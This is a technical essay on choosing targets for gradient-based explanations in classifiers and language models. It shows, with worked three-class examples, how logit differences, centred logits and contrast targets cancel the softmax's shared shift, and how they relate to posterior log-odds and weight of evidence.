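# Logit differences as targets for gradient-based explanations: what they cancel, what they track and what they lose

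## Why the gradient of a single logit is ambiguous

A neural-network classifier produces one number for every class it can choose between. These numbers are its logits, and $f_i(x)$ will stand for the logit of class $i$ on the input $x$. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the network passes the logits through the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

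$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the log of the probability of the correct class.

A language model has the same last step, with tokens (words or fragments of words) in place of classes. The model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the final hidden state, and has an output embedding vector $e_i$ for each token in its vocabulary. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, write the logit of token $i$ as the dot product $e_i \cdot h$. The softmax over the whole vocabulary (50,304 tokens in their experiments) then gives each token's probability of coming next.

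People use gradient-based explanations to find out which parts of an input a prediction depends on. They pick one scalar output of the network, the attribution target, and compute its derivative with respect to every pixel or every coordinate of the word vectors. A large derivative means a small change there would move the target a lot.

The best-known early version for deep image classifiers is the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, $f_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. Close to any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three channels.

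Two common variants start from the same derivatives. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that each record where in the image one learned pattern occurs. It then averages the gradient over each map, sums the maps using those averages as weights, and sets negative values to zero.

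### Class scores and probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues computed their saliency maps from the unnormalised class score, or logit, rather than the more obvious target, the class probability. They gave no separate argument for this choice, but they had used the same score for a related technique in the same paper, a search for a synthetic image that maximises a class's score. There they explained that a probability can rise because other classes fall. For example, if the logits are (2, 1, 0) and a change to the image lowers the second from 1 to −3, the probability of the first class rises from 0.665 to 0.876, although its own logit hasn't changed. They also tried maximising the probability and got less striking images.

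Saturation is another reason to prefer the logit to the probability. The derivative of a probability with respect to its own logit is $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is 0.22 at a probability of 0.665 and close to zero when the network is nearly certain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports an extreme case in which ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when the target was the logit but not when it was the probability. The log-probability has the same problem, because its derivative with respect to the logit is $1 - p_c$, which also approaches zero. For this reason *GAUGE* (2026), which classifies from several kinds of data when some are missing, still uses the predicted class's logit as its target.

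But in the same comparison of Grad-CAM targets, the logit did worse than the probability on an image with a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM on the tiger-cat logit highlighted the boxer, while Grad-CAM on the probability highlighted the cat. One image proves little, but this is the kind of mistake to expect if the gradient of a logit contains something besides the evidence that favours its class over the others.

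### Adding the same quantity to every logit

Adding 10 to each of the logits (2, 1, 0) gives (12, 11, 10). Every exponential grows by the factor $e^{10}$, and so does their sum, so the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This is called the shift invariance of the softmax. A constant shift doesn't change the gradient of a logit, because the derivative of a constant is zero. But the probabilities also stay the same if the shift varies from one input to the next, as long as it is the same for all classes.

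Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has logits $(2x_1,\ x_1,\ 0)$, so $x_2$ has no influence on its predictions. Adding $10x_2$ to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities for any image. When both pixels equal 1, for example, the logits go from (2, 1, 0) to (12, 11, 10). But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10), so the irrelevant pixel $x_2$ scores five times as high as $x_1$ in a saliency map. Gradient times input gives the same scores at that image.

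Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the general point. Let $g$ be any differentiable function of the input, and replace every $f_i$ by $f_i + g$. The gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. The loss does not change, and neither does its gradient with respect to the input,

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j,$$

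because the probabilities sum to one and the two contributions of $\nabla g$ cancel. The part of a logit's gradient that comes from such a term is its shared component. Since $g$ was arbitrary, someone who knew the network's probabilities at every possible input still could not work out the gradient of a single logit from them.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", which is a little strong. A logit's gradient is a fact about the particular network it was computed from. But it has no fixed relation to how that network classifies, which is usually what a person looking at a saliency map wants to know.

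In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) take a network with a linear last layer and add a number $\delta$ to the weights that connect one feature map to every class. All the logits rise by $\delta$ times that map's average activation, so the predictions don't change, but the heatmap of every class brightens wherever the feature map is active. With a large enough negative $\delta$, a feature map that counted as evidence for a class starts to count against it, and the region it marked disappears from the heatmap.

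Setpal and Liu (2026) make a similar observation about HiResCAM in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradient and activation position by position, so that the entries of a class's heatmap add up to its logit. Adding the same matrix to the heatmaps of all classes doesn't change the probabilities they imply, whatever the matrix is. For a heatmap of 7 by 7 positions, that leaves 49 numbers undetermined.

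The ambiguity also affects comparisons between parts of a network. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, imagine one unit that raises every logit at the rate $K_1$ and another that raises every logit at the rate $K_2$ near a given input. Neither unit affects the probabilities there, but an explanation of one logit will still rank the units by $K_1$ and $K_2$. Two training runs could in principle produce networks with the same predictions and opposite rankings.

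### An altered network and ordinary ones

Lerma and Lucas went on to build a network with this defect in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They took VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They then added 10 times this sum to every logit, without retraining the network or changing the images.

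The altered network returns the same probabilities as the original, and Grad-CAM on the probabilities draws the same heatmaps. Grad-CAM on the logits does not. Where it should have marked a soccer ball, it lit up the upper-left corner of the image. It lit up that corner again when Lerma and Lucas explained the class "maze" on the same photograph, and again on a picture of a dog. (That the corner in particular lights up is slightly odd. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions before it weights the maps, which ought to spread the added term to wherever total activation is high. Lerma and Lucas don't discuss this, and their argument needs only that the heatmap changes while the predictions don't.)

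They also point out that more training would not repair the altered network. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero, and the trainable weights receive the same updates as they would without it. They infer from this that a similar distortion might arise unintentionally.

The demonstration shows that the ambiguity can occur in a real network of ordinary design, and that no test of the network's predictions would reveal it. It isn't evidence that ordinary training produces a large shared component, because Lerma and Lucas added theirs by hand and chose its size. The derivative of the loss with respect to a shared term is zero, so the loss favors neither removing such a term nor creating one.

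There is some evidence that the optimiser gives language models a component shared by all the output embeddings. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) examines how training changes the mean output embedding, $\mu$. At each step the loss gradients of the embeddings sum to zero, again because the probabilities sum to one. Plain gradient descent applies the same step size to every token, so $\mu$ stays where it started. Adam, the optimiser that most developers of language models use, rescales each token's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Rare tokens get relatively larger steps, so the steps no longer sum to zero and $\mu$ drifts away from the origin.

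The drift is large. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters trained with standard Adam, the length of $\mu$ was 0.63 to 0.82 of the average embedding length, and at each size it was greatest with the most training data. With a modified Adam that uses one common scale for all tokens, the ratio was 0.01 to 0.03, at a similar test loss.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk studied embedding quality and did not discuss explanations, but their work is easy to connect to them. The logit of token $i$ is $e_i \cdot h$, so its gradient with respect to the hidden state is $e_i$, which equals $\mu + (e_i - \mu)$. The first term is the same for every token and does not affect the probabilities, yet in these models it makes up a large part of a typical single-logit gradient.

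Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, show that the shared component can be changed in newer models without affecting their predictions. Before compressing the output head, the matrix whose rows are the output embeddings, they subtracted a multiple of $\mu$ from every row. In all seven heads they checked, including those of Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, the shifted versions reproduced the original probabilities to within rounding error before compression. Gemma 4 needed a correction because it squashes its logits with a nonlinear function before the softmax, and a uniform shift before that function is not uniform after it. The version of Phi-4-mini's head that compressed best had $4\mu$ subtracted, which leaves an average row of $-3\mu$. Two heads with the same predictions can therefore have shared components that point in opposite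 directions and differ threefold in length.

This is far from a general finding. The models in which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the drift are small by current standards and use one matrix for both input and output embeddings. The measurement also concerns the last hidden state, whereas a gradient with respect to the input passes back through the rest of the network. Some developers also restrain the shared term on purpose, for example with the z-loss, which penalizes the squared log of the softmax denominator. That denominator changes when all logits shift together. In experiments by Stollenwerk and colleagues, the mean logit of unrestrained models diverged at high learning rates, while the z-loss kept it under control. None of this work measures the shared component in an image classifier.

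If the gradients of logits could be almost anything, it is strange that those of standard image classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the logits also contain an implicit model of how probable the inputs are. If so, the component that the logits share may hold useful information.

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to explain a logit difference, $f_i(x) - f_j(x)$, because any term $g$ common to both logits cancels. How well this works depends on two questions. The first is whether the gradient of the difference tracks the posterior log-odds, $\log p(i \mid x) - \log p(j \mid x)$, and if so, whether $p$ is the network's predicted distribution or the true distribution that generated the data. The second is what else the subtraction removes besides $g$.

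## How subtracting logits removes the shared component

If someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to two logits and then subtracts one from the other, the function drops out:

$$(f_i + g) - (f_j + g) = f_i - f_j$$

The gradient of a logit difference is therefore $\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j$, whatever $g$ is. In the two-pixel classifier with logits $(2x_1,\ x_1,\ 0)$, the first logit minus the second is $x_1$, and adding $10x_2$ to all three logits doesn't change this difference. The irrelevant pixel $x_2$ therefore scores zero.

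The proof holds for any network architecture, training method or size of $g$, but $g$ must be identical in both logits. If one logit contains $10x_2$ and the other $9x_2$, subtracting the second from the first leaves $x_2$. This term should remain because it changes the odds between the two classes.

### The zero-sum rule

Subtraction is the simplest case of a general rule. Take any weighted sum of the logits with fixed weights, $T = \sum_i c_i f_i$. Adding $g$ to every logit changes $T$ by

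$$\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)\, g(x)$$

A fixed weighted sum of logits is shift-invariant exactly when its weights sum to zero. If they do, adding the same function $g$ to every logit leaves the sum unchanged, whatever $g$ is. If they don't, even adding $10x_2$ to every logit changes both the target and its gradient. A logit difference is therefore shift-invariant, because its weights are 1 and −1, but a single logit is not, because its only weight is 1.

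A version of the rule also covers probabilities, even though they aren't weighted sums of logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of any smooth function of the logits is a weighted sum of the gradients $\nabla f_i$. Each weight is the derivative of the function with respect to $f_i$, so the weights can change from input to input. If raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the function unchanged, the weights sum to zero at every input. Lerma and Lucas work this out for the probability of class $c$. The logit for class $c$ has weight $p_c(1 - p_c)$, every other logit has weight $-p_c p_i$, and the weights sum to $p_c(1 - \sum_i p_i) = 0$.

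How much do the logits contain besides the arbitrary shift? With $K$ classes, pick one as a reference, say the last, and subtract its logit from each of the others. The resulting $K - 1$ differences determine all the probabilities. They also determine every other difference, since $f_A - f_B = (f_A - f_C) - (f_B - f_C)$, and every zero-sum target, since

$$\sum_i c_i f_i = \sum_{i<K} c_i\,(f_i - f_K) \quad \text{when} \quad \sum_i c_i = 0$$

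$K$ logits hold $K - 1$ independent log-odds and one shared shift that doesn't affect the probabilities. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) states the same fact in linear algebra. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which turns a small change in the logits into a change in the probabilities, sends the vector of all ones to zero. Because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, the matrix sends only multiples of that vector to zero, so adding the same constant to every logit is the only change that leaves the probabilities the same.

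A single logit difference keeps one of the $K - 1$ log-odds. In an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, that is one of 999.

### An example with three classes

Suppose that at some input a classifier gives class A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and that the gradients of their logits with respect to two input features are

$$\nabla f_A = (2, 5), \qquad \nabla f_B = (1, 5), \qquad \nabla f_C = (0, 2)$$

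Judged by the raw gradient of A, feature 2 matters two and a half times as much as feature 1. The gradient of A − B is (1, 0), so feature 2 doesn't affect the choice between A and B. The gradient of A − C is (2, 3), so feature 2 matters more than feature 1 in the choice between A and C.

Adding $10x_2$ to every logit changes the raw gradients for A, B and C to (2, 15), (1, 15) and (0, 12), so feature 2 seems to matter seven and a half times as much as feature 1 for A. The gradient of A − B is still (1, 0), and that of A − C is still (2, 3).

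### Averages of logit differences

Someone who doesn't want to choose a single foil can compare A with several classes at once. The usual shift-invariant targets for class $i$ all average the differences $f_i - f_j$, sometimes with a scale factor. They differ in how much weight they give each alternative.

The centred logit counts all classes equally. It is the logit minus the mean of all logits, or equivalently

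$$f_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j f_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (f_i - f_j)$$

In the example the mean gradient is (1, 4), so centred A has the gradient (1, 1). Centring is common in work on language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) centres all logits over the vocabulary before measuring how much each layer contributes to the predicted token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a study of how later parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, also centres the logits. It notes that centring would hide any compensation that came from adding the same constant to every token's logit. This limitation is easy to accept, since such a constant doesn't change any probability.

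One can also centre the weights once instead of centring the logits each time. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) subtracts the mean row from every row of a bias-free output head, so the logits are centred for every hidden state. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses a centred row to decide which parts of a transformer drive a prediction. Each feed-forward unit or attention channel adds some multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state, and the paper scores it by how far that addition points along the predicted token's output embedding minus the average embedding.

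Mean contrast is nearly the same as the centred logit. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) defines it for a linear model as the target class's weights minus the average weights of the other $K - 1$ classes, all multiplied by the input. Because the average leaves out the target, mean contrast is $K/(K-1)$ times the centred logit, a factor of 1.5 with three classes and 1.001 with a thousand.

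Wang and Wang trace the idea to *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018). Gu and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class's score backwards through the network and splits it among the units of each layer, keeping the total constant. Plain LRP gave them almost the same map for every class, so they made a second map by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes and propagating that back. They then subtracted the second map from the first and kept the positive part.

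This original version doesn't quite follow the zero-sum rule. It replaces the other classes' scores with the target's, which in effect multiplies each of their maps by a ratio of two logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes that ratio. For example, logits of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2, but adding 10 to both reduces it to 1.17. Wang and Wang's linear formula has no such ratio and is exactly invariant to these shifts.

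Mean contrast cancels the shared component only if the sum of the other classes' gradients is divided by $K - 1$. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) omit this division from the formula they print in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The weights in that formula sum to $2 - K$, so for ImageNet it would multiply a shared component by −998 instead of removing it. This is probably a misprint, because they call it an average in the same sentence and later mention the small scaling factor.

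Maximum contrast puts all the weight on one alternative, the class with the highest logit other than the target. In the example, this gives A − B for A and B − A for B, so the explanations of the two most probable classes are always each other's negative. The explanation also changes abruptly when a different class becomes the runner-up.

### Log-probabilities and weighted contrast

Explaining a log-probability amounts to averaging the differences by predicted probability. To see this, write

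$$\log p_i = f_i - \log \sum_j \exp f_j$$

The derivative of the last term, the log-sum-exp, with respect to $f_j$ is $p_j$. Therefore

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j = \sum_j p_j\, \nabla (f_i - f_j)$$

where the second step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the weighted average of the gradients is (1.5, 4.7), which leaves (0.5, 0.3) for $\log p_A$. The gradient of the probability itself follows from the derivative of the logarithm:

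$$\nabla p_i = p_i\, \nabla \log p_i$$

For A this is (0.3, 0.18), the same direction at 0.6 times the length.

The average for $\log p_i$ includes the difference between class $i$ and itself, which is always zero. When $p_i$ is large, this zero has most of the weight and shrinks the result. Wang and Wang's own proposal, weighted contrast, leaves it out. They apply a softmax to the logits of the other classes only, which gives each class $s$ the weight $\alpha_s = p_s/(1 - p_t)$, where $t$ is the target class. Substituting $p_s = (1 - p_t)\alpha_s$ into the formula for the log-probability gives

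$$\nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla f_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla f_s\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast. In the example, B has weight 0.75 and C has weight 0.25, so the weighted contrast is (1.25, 0.75). Multiplying it by 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.3), as before.

Wang and Wang describe weighted contrast as equivalent to explaining the probability. That is right about direction but not about size, since the probability's gradient is smaller by the factor $p_t(1 - p_t)$. The scalar whose gradient matches weighted contrast in size as well is

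$$f_t - \log \sum_{s \neq t} \exp f_s = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

the log-odds of the target class against all the others together. The log-sum-exp here works as a smooth maximum. If one alternative is much more probable than the rest, weighted contrast is close to maximum contrast, and if the alternatives are all equally probable, it equals mean contrast.

| Target for class A | Weights on A, B, C | Gradient | After adding $10x_2$ to every logit |
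|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1, 0, 0 | (2, 5) | (2, 15) |
| A − B (maximum contrast) | 1, −1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A − C | 1, 0, −1 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Centred logit | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mean contrast | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Weighted contrast | 1, −0.75, −0.25 | (1.25, 0.75) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Log-probability | 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3) |
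| Probability | 0.24, −0.18, −0.06 | (0.3, 0.18) | (0.3, 0.18) |

All the targets below the first row remove the shared component completely, so shift invariance gives no reason to prefer one to another. The choice depends on which comparison a person wants. In a language model, centring compares the predicted token with an average dominated by tokens that had no chance of coming next. Weighted contrast compares it mostly with the tokens that did. (Which target gives the most useful heatmaps is a matter for experiment.)

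### Confident predictions

The factor $1 - p_t$ makes the gradients of saturated probabilities and log-probabilities vanish. If the logit gradients in the example stay the same, but A has a probability of 0.999 and B and C share the remaining 0.001 in the same three-to-one ratio, the weighted contrast is still (1.25, 0.75), while the gradient of $\log p_A$ is now (0.00125, 0.00075). The gradient of the logit difference A − B is still (1, 0). The softmax doesn't shrink this gradient, though a logit difference can have a gradient of zero for other reasons, for instance because the network is flat around that input.

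The same algebra holds for Grad-CAM. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM heatmap for the logit of class $c$, before negative values become zero. A theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives the heatmap for the probability as

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, (E_c - E_k)$$

(The middle lines of the printed proof reverse the difference, but the final formula is correct.) The theorem follows from the formula for $\nabla p_c$, because Grad-CAM averages gradients and multiplies them by fixed activations, and both operations are linear. The theorem explains why only the heatmap for the logit marked the dog in the photograph of the tiger cat and the boxer, because the formula subtracts the boxer's heatmap from the cat's.

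Setting negative values to zero is not linear, so it matters whether this is done before or after subtracting the heatmaps. If a region has the value −1 in the heatmap for A and −3 in the heatmap for B, subtracting B from A gives 2, which counts in favour of A over B. Setting negative values to zero in both heatmaps before subtracting gives 0.

Grad-CAM on the probability failed to mark the axolotl, and rounding may be the cause. A small factor in front of a heatmap shouldn't matter by itself, since software normally rescales heatmaps before displaying them. But in single precision, a probability as close to 1 as the axolotl's rounds to exactly 1. The computed weight on the axolotl's own logit, $p_c(1 - p_c)$, is then exactly 0, while the tiny negative weights on the other logits stay nonzero. The weights no longer sum to zero, and rescaling can't restore the comparison between the axolotl's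 logit and the others.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes a different remedy, a target called ReST that adds the logit to the log-probability. This keeps the gradient from vanishing, but it also brings back the whole shared component, because the logit has a weight of 1 and the log-probability's weights sum to 0, so ReST's weights sum to 1. In the three-class example, ReST's gradient for A is (2.5, 5.3), and adding $10x_2$ to every logit changes it to (2.5, 15.3). Weighted contrast and the logit difference avoid both the vanishing gradient and the shared component.

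Rescaling also explains why Lerma and Lucas could barely see any difference between Grad-CAM heatmaps when they used the log-probability as the target instead of the probability. At any single input, the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_c$, which rescaling removes. They did see differences with RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients along a series of inputs leading up to the image. Because $p_c$ changes along the series, the probability gives some steps more weight than the log-probability does.

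### The shared component and the common part of a pair

With $10x_2$ added to all three logits, feature 2 raises A and B at a rate of 15 and C at a rate of 12. A − B removes feature 2's effect entirely, because it is the same for A and B. The 10 belongs to the shared component, so no probability depends on it. But feature 2 also raises A and B faster than C, by 3, and that difference affects the probabilities of all three classes.

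Suppose the logits are linear, so their gradients stay constant over larger steps. If $x_2$ increases by 1, C's logit falls by 3 relative to the other two, and the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.663, 0.331 and 0.006. If $x_2$ instead decreases by 1, they become 0.206, 0.103 and 0.691. A remains twice as probable as B in both cases, so an explanation of A − B alone would give feature 2 a score of zero, even though decreasing it by 1 changes the prediction from A to C.

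An explanation can be correct without the shared component. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday parallel. An explanation of why a company hired one person rather than another may not need to mention a degree that both have. Omitting the degree makes the explanation shorter, though perhaps the company would have hired neither person without it. Researchers sometimes remove a shared component on purpose. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on the internals of language models, recommends the logit difference partly because it controls for components that raise the logits of both candidate answers, such as the names Mary and John in its example.

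Subtracting one logit from another removes the component shared by all logits, which loses no information about predictions. It also removes anything else the two logits have in common, which suits some questions but not others. Confusing these two effects would make a logit difference look like a complete account of a prediction, when it compares only one pair of logits.

The boundary between the shared component and the rest is less definite than the example suggests, because the original gradients for feature 2 (5, 5 and 2) may already have included a shared component. Taking that component to be 2 leaves (3, 3, 0), while taking it to be 4, the mean, leaves (1, 1, −2). The probabilities are consistent with both choices and determine the gap of 3 between the first two gradients and C's, which is the same in both. Centring is therefore a convention for choosing one set of logits among many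 equivalent ones.

*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) uses another convention. Its models have a separate curve for each feature and class, and people read the curves directly. The raw curves can mislead them. In the three-class example, the logit of C rises with feature 2 at a rate of 2, while the probability of C falls. The paper's method shifts all classes together to produce an equivalent model that is easier to interpret.

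Comparing A with more than one class can restore components that cancel in A − B. Weighted contrast gives feature 2 a score of 0.75, all of it from the comparison with C, but this score depends on C having enough probability. If the probabilities of A, B and C were 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, weighted contrast would be about (1.00, 0.01), almost the same as A − B. A large enough drop in $x_2$ would still change the prediction to C, but only the explicit difference A − C would show this at that input.

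### The final linear layer

In most classifiers the last layer is linear, so that $f_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the last hidden vector, $w_i$ is the row of weights for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. The difference between two logits is then

$$f_i - f_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h + (b_i - b_j)$$

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to $h$ is $w_i - w_j$. Adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to every row of the last layer's weight matrix changes each logit by $\Delta w \cdot h$ but does not change $w_i - w_j$. Backpropagation then multiplies $w_i - w_j$ by the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the input, which are the same for all classes. A shared term in the last layer's weights therefore has no effect on the input gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass.

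In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show how much such a vector can affect explanations of single logits. They took a frozen image network with a linear classifier on top and built a second classifier with the same predictions by adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix. They then arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own image. With LRP, that share was 65.7% for one classifier and 11.9% for the other.

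Jacovi and colleagues project $h$ onto the difference of rows $u = w_i - w_j$, where $i$ is the predicted class and $j$ the foil. Any direction at right angles to $u$ supports both classes equally, so they call such directions "contrastively irrelevant" and discard them. Discarding them preserves the difference between the two logits but can change both by the same amount, so the paper's statement that it doesn't influence the two logits isn't quite right. In the three-class example, with the features standing in for $h$, $u$ is (1, 0). The projection deletes feature 2, which lowers the logits of A and B by $5x_2$ each and that of C by $2x_2$, so the three probabilities change although the odds of A against B do not. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring effects on $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$, which doesn't depend on the other classes.

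With only two classes, there is no third class for shared evidence to count against, and the probabilities depend only on the logit difference. Many two-class networks compute this difference directly as a single output $y$, which they turn into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-y})$. Wang and Wang point out that $y$ corresponds to $y_1 - y_2$ in a network with two outputs and a softmax, so explaining $y$ already means explaining a difference. Explaining $y_1$ alone in the softmax version would be inconsistent with that.

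Networks that apply a separate sigmoid to each of many classes and train with binary cross-entropy, which evaluates each class's output separately, also have no free shift, because raising all the logits together would change the outputs and the loss. Gairola and colleagues recommend training the last layer this way because it makes single-logit explanations more specific to their class.

For a softmax classifier, it makes no difference whether one subtracts logits or log-probabilities. Both log-probabilities contain the same log-sum-exp, which cancels like any other shared term:

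$$\log p_i - \log p_j = f_i - f_j$$

In the example, $\nabla \log p_A$ is (0.5, 0.3) and $\nabla \log p_B$ is (−0.5, 0.3), so their difference is again (1, 0). The difference in probabilities, $p_A - p_B$, is a different target, with gradient (0.45, 0.09). It is also shift-invariant, but it gives feature 2 a positive score because increasing $x_2$ moves probability from C to A and B, and A gains twice as much as B.

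## In what sense the difference equals the posterior log-odds

In any softmax classifier, $f_i - f_j$ equals $\log p_i - \log p_j$ at every input, so its gradient is the gradient of the model's own log-odds. This holds even for a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels.

People usually want more than this from a heatmap. They hope it shows what in the image really favours one class over the other. Let $L_{ij}(x)$ be the true log-odds, the log of how much more often an input like $x$ belongs to class $i$ than to class $j$. Then

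$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) = L_{ij}(x) + e(x)$$

where $e$ is the model's error. The model's log-odds match the true ones in value when $e$ is close to zero. Their gradients match when $\nabla e$ is close to zero, which is a separate condition.

If a model's log-odds are too high by 2 at every input, all the values are wrong, but the gradient is exactly right because the derivative of a constant is zero. If an overconfident model doubles the true log-odds, its gradient is twice as long but has the right direction, so the heatmap looks the same after rescaling. But an error that is tiny everywhere can still have a large gradient if it rises and falls over short distances.

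With unlimited data, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones wherever inputs occur, but the loss has no term for the gradients with respect to the input.

Calibration is a weaker condition than the logit difference equalling the true posterior log-odds. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 for a class belong to that class, and likewise for other probabilities. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. But its logit differences are constant and their gradients are zero, so good calibration is poor evidence that a heatmap is right.

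### Bayes' rule and the class-conditional scores

Bayes' rule gives $p(i \mid x) = p(x \mid i)\,p(i)/p(x)$. Dividing this by the same expression for class $j$ cancels $p(x)$, and taking logs gives

$$\log \frac{p(i \mid x)}{p(j \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(x \mid i)}{p(x \mid j)} + \log \frac{p(i)}{p(j)}$$

The first term on the right, the log-likelihood ratio, compares how probable the input is within each class. The other term, the prior log-odds, compares how common the classes are. It doesn't depend on $x$, so it drops out of the gradient:

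$$\nabla L_{ij} = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right is a score, the gradient of a log-density with respect to the input. It points in the direction in which the density of inputs from that class increases fastest.

Suppose a single feature $x_1$ is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The scores are $1 - x_1$ for A and $-1 - x_1$ for B. At $x_1 = 3$ they are −2 and −4. Both log-densities fall as $x_1$ increases from there, but B's falls faster, so the log-odds of A rise at a rate of 2. The difference between the scores is 2 at every value of $x_1$.

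If the two classes are equally common, an input with $x_1 = 1$ has log-odds of 2 and belongs to A with probability 0.88. If only 1% of cases belong to A, the log-odds are −2.6 and the probability is 0.07. The gradient of the log-odds is 2 in both cases. Practitioners often rebalance a training set in which one class is rare. If the model fits well, rebalancing shouldn't change the gradient of a logit difference, but it does change the gradient of the probability, from 0.13 to 0.21 in this example. With more than two classes, it can also change weighted contrast, which weights each alternative by its probability.

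Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the gradient of a single logit as one of these scores, taken from the implicit density model. The log-odds don't depend on that interpretation, because only the difference between the two scores affects them. Scores of −2 and −4 give the same difference as scores of 7 and 5, so even an exact log-odds gradient doesn't determine either score.

### Weight of evidence

The log-likelihood ratio is also called the weight of evidence, a concept that the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace it to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. In their example, a fever roughly doubles a patient's odds of having the flu. The weight of this evidence is log 2, or about 0.69, however common the flu is.

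The weight of evidence from two observations is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. According to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Good proved that, up to a constant factor, no other measure satisfies a short list of requirements that includes this additivity.

If a model's log-odds are correct, its logit difference is the weight of evidence plus a constant, so the two have the same gradient. The constant also cancels between inputs, so if the logit difference is 1 for one image and 4 for another, the second contains 3 more units of evidence for $i$ over $j$. A gradient gives only the rate at which the evidence changes. Part of an image can contain strong evidence and still have a gradient near zero, because small changes to it barely change the evidence.

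Alvarez-Melis and colleagues built a method that displays the amount of evidence as a weight for each feature or group of features. It rules out classes in stages. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first show the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases. The method requires class-conditional densities, which an ordinary classifier doesn't supply, so they fit a separate density model to the classifier's predictions.

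They display the prior log-odds separately because people tend to neglect base rates. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the tool, and seven had trouble with prior probabilities during the tutorial, though participants could still use the weights to answer questions. The gradient of a logit difference avoids this difficulty by leaving out the priors, but it therefore doesn't show whether a class was likely to begin with.

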